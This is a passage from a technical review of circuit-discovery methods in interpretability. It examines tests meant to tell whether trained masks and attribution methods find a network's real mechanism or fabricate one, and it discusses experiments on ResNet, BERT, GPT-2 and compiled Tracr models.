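| Replacement | Zero | Shifting later components by deleting constant signals |
| | Mean | Favouring the most common answer |
| | Corrupted example | Responding in a new way to the difference between two prompts |
| | Optimal constant | Adding a trained constant signal for each removed component |
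| Target | Correct labels | Solving the task where the full network fails |
| | Full network's top answer | Answering confidently where the full network is nearly undecided |
| | Full network's probabilities | Reaching the same probabilities by another route |
| Readout | The network's own | Nothing new |
| | Trained scale and shift | Turning a weak signal into a confident answer |
| | Trained layer | Learning the task from whatever signals the mask lets through |

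## Which tests tell a found mechanism from a fabricated one?

A fabricated circuit can be perfectly faithful, so comparing its output with the full network's can't expose it. A useful test has to examine the unmasked network as well, or use a network whose mechanism researchers already know.

### Random networks and inverted masks

If a mask gives the same result on an untrained network, that result is no evidence of what the network learned. Cao and colleagues compared the accuracy of masks on trained and reset versions of BERT. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) added a removal test in *Break It Down*, where they studied whether a network that learns a rule with two conditions uses separate weights for each.

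In one task, a network sees four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth image, which breaks at least one of these conditions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network turns each image into a vector and chooses the one least similar to the rest. Two more vision tasks combine one of these conditions with a rule about the number of shapes. In the language tasks, the network compares four sentences, and the odd one breaks grammatical agreement, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young".

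Lepori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 on the images, and BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, on the sentences. Nearly all of these networks scored above 99%. A vision transformer never reached the 90% they required, so they left it out.

They then froze each network and used continuous sparsification to train a weight mask for one condition at a time. To find the weights for "inside", they trained the mask to pick the image in which neither shape is inside the other, whether or not the shapes touch. They tested the subnetwork on two sets of examples. The odd image fails only the "inside" condition in the first set and only the "touching" condition in the second. If the mask has isolated the weights that detect "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the first set. Inverting the mask removes those weights, so the remaining network should do better on the second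 set.

The table shows in how many cases each effect was significant at the 5% level. The last column compares removal in trained networks with the same procedure on random ones.

| Network | Cases | Subnetwork better on its own condition | Remaining network better on the other condition | Removal effect differs from random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 6 | 6 | 2 | Not reported |
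| BERT-Small | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The subnetworks were selective in all 16 cases, but removing them caused selective damage in only 8. Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks often handle at least some conditions in separate subnetworks. The separation was more consistent in BERT-Small when training started from pretrained weights, but pretraining made no obvious difference on the images.

Learning masks on random networks also produced selective subnetworks, and for ResNet-50 these were not significantly less selective than the ones in trained networks. Finding a selective subnetwork is therefore no evidence that the network learned the condition separately, so the argument depends on the removal test. In random ResNet-50s, removing the subnetwork left accuracy at chance on both conditions. In random BERT-Smalls, the remaining network often did well on the condition whose subnetwork was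 removed and badly on the other, which is the reverse of selective damage.

The comparison with random networks is weaker than it looks. A random ResNet-50 presumably can't do either part of the task before masking, so there is no ability for masking to remove. For the verb condition in BERT-Small, removal had no significant effect in the trained networks. They differed significantly from the random networks largely because the random ones changed in the opposite direction.

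The choice of mask settings also favoured the trained networks. For each network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and masked layers. From the combinations that produced a subnetwork with at least 90% accuracy, they chose the one where removing the subnetwork did the most selective damage on validation data. They then reused these settings on the random networks without a separate search. The significance tests rely on at most three networks per vision task, and the method for estimating errors tends to underestimate them with so few networks.

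The labels used to train the masks are another concern. The original network learned that an image with one shape inside the other, but not touching it, breaks the rule. The mask for "inside" was trained to treat the same image as correct. Because the full network was not trained to produce that label, the mask is more likely to create a new mechanism than it would be if the labels matched.

A network trained on a different rule would be a harder control than a random one. For example, one could train a mask for "touching" on a ResNet-50 that was trained on "inside" and number. That network has useful visual features, but its training never required it to detect touching. If mask training still produced a selective subnetwork, that would show that one can be fabricated from weights trained for other rules.

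### What selective damage can and can't show

Selective damage shows that the removed weights matter to one condition in the trained network, but not that they do the same thing there as in the isolated subnetwork. In the made-up network with components A, B, C and D, the fabricated circuit consists of A and C. Removing them leaves nothing to cancel B's signal. If a later component uses that signal, the network may give the wrong answer, and the fabricated circuit would then pass the removal test.

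Removing a subnetwork may do no selective damage because the network has a backup, the two conditions share weights, or the mask fabricated the subnetwork. Csordás and colleagues note that inverted masks can only analyse functions that use entirely separate weights.

On the task that combines number and touching, removal in ResNet-50 was selective for touching but not for number. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handles touching in a small, separate subnetwork and spreads number more widely. Their counts of kept weights don't fit this explanation very well. In two of the three networks, the masks for touching kept between 31% and 42% of the weights they covered, while the masks for number kept less than 3%. Inverting such a small mask removes very little, so the network may have had other ways to count the shapes, or training the mask may have created a new way.

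They also pruned the three ResNet-50s for this task, repeated the analysis on the smaller networks, and got similar results. Pruning leaves fewer weights from which mask training could assemble a new mechanism, so this is mild evidence against fabrication.

### Masking half of the layers

Csordás and colleagues tested their masks by applying each one to only about half of a network's layers, the early ones in one version and the late ones in the other. If masking had changed how the network does the task, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones.

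They tried this on a transformer that translates SCAN commands, a small image classifier, and several feedforward networks and LSTMs that do arithmetic. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. Masking the early layers lowered accuracy more than masking the late ones, perhaps because the unmasked late layers still relied on inputs that the mask had removed.

The one failure was a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 units, which had to compute two separate sums. Masking its early layers lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy stayed well above the 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing both sums correctly. A version with 800 units per layer, and about a sixth as many weights between hidden layers, behaved like the other networks.

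Csordás and colleagues speculate that the larger network combines several pathways to produce its answer. The mask would cut some of these pathways in the early layers, and their unmasked later halves would then produce errors. Fabrication could cause the same failure, since the masked early layers might produce signals that only the masked late layers can use. Either way, the failure is a bad sign for large language models, which have far more spare capacity than this network.

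The test also misses fabrication that happens within one half. Suppose A is in the early layers and B, C and D are in the late ones. With only the early layers masked, B cancels A as usual and D gives the right answer. With only the late layers masked, B and D are gone, so C receives A's signal and also gives the right answer. If B were in the early layers instead, masking only the late layers would reveal the fabrication, because A and B would cancel and D would be gone.

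### Removing one edge from the circuit and from the model

Bhaskar and colleagues compare the importance of individual edges inside and outside the circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $e$ an edge that the circuit keeps. They measure

$$m_e = \mathrm{KL}\big(M \,\|\, M \setminus e\big), \qquad c_e = \mathrm{KL}\big(M \,\|\, C \setminus e\big).$$

The effect $m_e$ is the change in the model's output when we remove edge $e$ from the model. The effect $c_e$ is the distance between the circuit's output and the model's when we remove the same edge from the circuit. If the circuit describes the model's computation, edges with a large $m_e$ should also have a large $c_e$.

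Bhaskar and colleagues plotted these two numbers for one circuit on each of their four GPT-2 tasks. The circuits kept between 1.2% and 3.6% of the edges, or roughly 400 to 1,160. The relationship was almost linear. Every edge in the circuit that affected the model also affected the circuit, and some edges had no effect on the model but a small effect on the circuit. They suggest that the model has backup components that the circuit left out. The model may also compensate for a lost part in a way the circuit can't.

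This is fairly good evidence against the simplest kind of fabrication. In the example, C contributes nothing to the full network's output, so removing its outgoing edge there has no effect, but removing that edge from the fabricated circuit stops the circuit from producing the answer. An edge like this would have an $m_e$ of zero and a large $c_e$, and Bhaskar and colleagues saw none in these four circuits.

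However, the test would miss the edge from A to C. Removing this edge from the full network leaves C with only B's signal, which can change the output. The edge therefore looks important in both the circuit and the full network, although A's signal has no net effect on C in the full network. The test could also miss a false route spread over many edges that each have a small effect in the circuit. Because the test covers only edges that the circuit keeps, it can't detect a mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

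Small values of $c_e$ are hard to interpret because even a useless edge has a $c_e$ equal to the circuit's own divergence from the model. Subtracting that divergence would show how much the edge itself matters to the circuit.

### Training the mask again

If a mask finds the network's only mechanism for a task, repeated runs should give much the same circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues tried 12 random seeds on each of three GPT-2 tasks. Faithfulness hardly varied across seeds, but most pairs of circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.5 to 0.7.

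For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.5 means they share two thirds of their edges, and 0.7 means they share 82%. Random circuits of the same sizes would have an overlap below 0.02. The circuits from different runs therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, but between a fifth and a third of each circuit depends on the seed.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some parts of the network are vital and others redundant. If two routes in the model do the same job, different runs may keep different ones. Csordás and colleagues make the same point about weight masks, adding that repeated masks would then differ even if the method worked perfectly. But fabrication could also explain the variation, because removing different parts might create different false routes to the same answer. Some of the varying edges may also do very little and remain only because the size limit leaves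 room for them.

Experiments on the unmasked network could help separate redundancy from fabrication when two runs find different routes. If the routes are redundant, removing either one from the full network should leave the behaviour mostly intact, and removing both should damage it. If both are fabricated, the real mechanism lies elsewhere, so the behaviour should survive the removal of both. Removing fabricated routes could still disturb a cancellation, so it would also help to measure what the routes carry in the intact network. Redundant routes carry information about the answer there, whereas C in the example receives no net signal from A and B.

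Backup components that become active only after damage make found and fabricated mechanisms harder to tell apart. Like fabricated routes, they may contribute little in the intact network. A circuit built from them counts as fabricated in the sense used here, even though the network can already use it.

High overlap doesn't rule out fabrication either, since every run might find the same fabricated mechanism. Overlap also poorly predicts the result of the removal test. Lepori and colleagues compared three masks per condition in one ResNet-50 trained on "inside" and number. The "inside" masks overlapped by at least 0.96 in every layer, but the number masks by only 0.13 to 0.52. Removal still did significant selective damage for both conditions.

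### Networks with known circuits

The most direct test is to run a method on a network whose circuit researchers already know. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to compile two programs, one that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x and one that reverses a list. The resulting transformers have two and three layers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges.

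This result shows that the method can work when there is a clear answer, but it is weak evidence about large trained models. A compiled transformer contains little besides its program, so there is little material for a fabricated mechanism. It has few alternative routes, and training has not added backups or signals that partly cancel. The compiler also gives each part a specific job, whereas trained models may use the same component for many tasks.

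In the compiled Tracr models, Bhaskar and colleagues set removed edges to zero, whereas in GPT-2 they used activations from corrupted examples. They also had to retune the sparsity pressure for the list-reversing program. Knowing the correct circuit makes it easier to tell when such settings are right, but nobody knows the correct circuit for CodeLlama-13B.

Newer benchmarks, such as *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), test more realistic models. Attribution methods and trained masks did best at locating circuits in *MIB*. But nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary trained models, so for these models the benchmark scores how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and a fabricated circuit can also score well. A useful benchmark for fabrication would need models that have known mechanisms and also contain backups, cancelling signals and components shared between tasks.

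### Does the circuit belong to this task?

Removing a circuit can hurt performance on a task even if the circuit isn't specific to that task, because the model may need the same parts for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits were task-specific, using six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found the circuits with attribution scores rather than trained masks. The scores came from EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and from RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

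Each task has 1,000 prompts, and a prompt's circuit is the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed from the model, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed.

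| Measure | Attribution method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (accuracy points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads with general-purpose roles, such as one that mostly attends to the first token.

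For most tasks, even the components that appeared in only one of two task circuits were not very specific to that task. Addition was the exception, because removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

These results may not carry over to trained masks, where training selects units together and penalizes each one selected. But the same problem affects any test that only removes a circuit and measures one task, including DiscoGP's completeness loss. Lepori and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing two conditions in the same network.

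Li and Subramani also found that the two attribution methods produced different circuits for the same task. These circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of attribution method can therefore matter more than the task, which would make agreement between a trained mask and an attribution circuit hard to interpret.

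### When one task has several mechanisms

Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompts may expose fabrication, since a false route may work only on prompts like those used in training. But a real circuit may also fail this test, because the full model may handle different prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues tested the usual assumption that a model has one mechanism per task. Like Li and Subramani, they used attribution scores instead of training masks.

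In one study, researchers tested whether circuits for two variants of the same task worked on each other's prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants of each task differed in features such as sentence structure, the number of people or the type of object. For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, depending on which models could do the task.

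| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Others may have been small, because Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall beyond sampling noise as a failure.

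When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Even those pairs had a median edge overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 when both transferred, so two circuits can share many edges without working on the same prompts.

A mask that fails on a new variant may therefore describe a real mechanism that the model uses only for the original prompts. If a mask succeeds on several variants, it may combine several mechanisms, as the circuits from mixed tasks did. Training a separate mask on each variant would help, especially if each mask also had a removal test in the full model.

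Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation, and they call for better metrics to detect such cases. Until those exist, they advise researchers to verify what they learn from a circuit on the full model wherever possible, whichever method found the circuit. Gao and colleagues did this by checking their bracket-counting circuit's prediction on the unpruned model.
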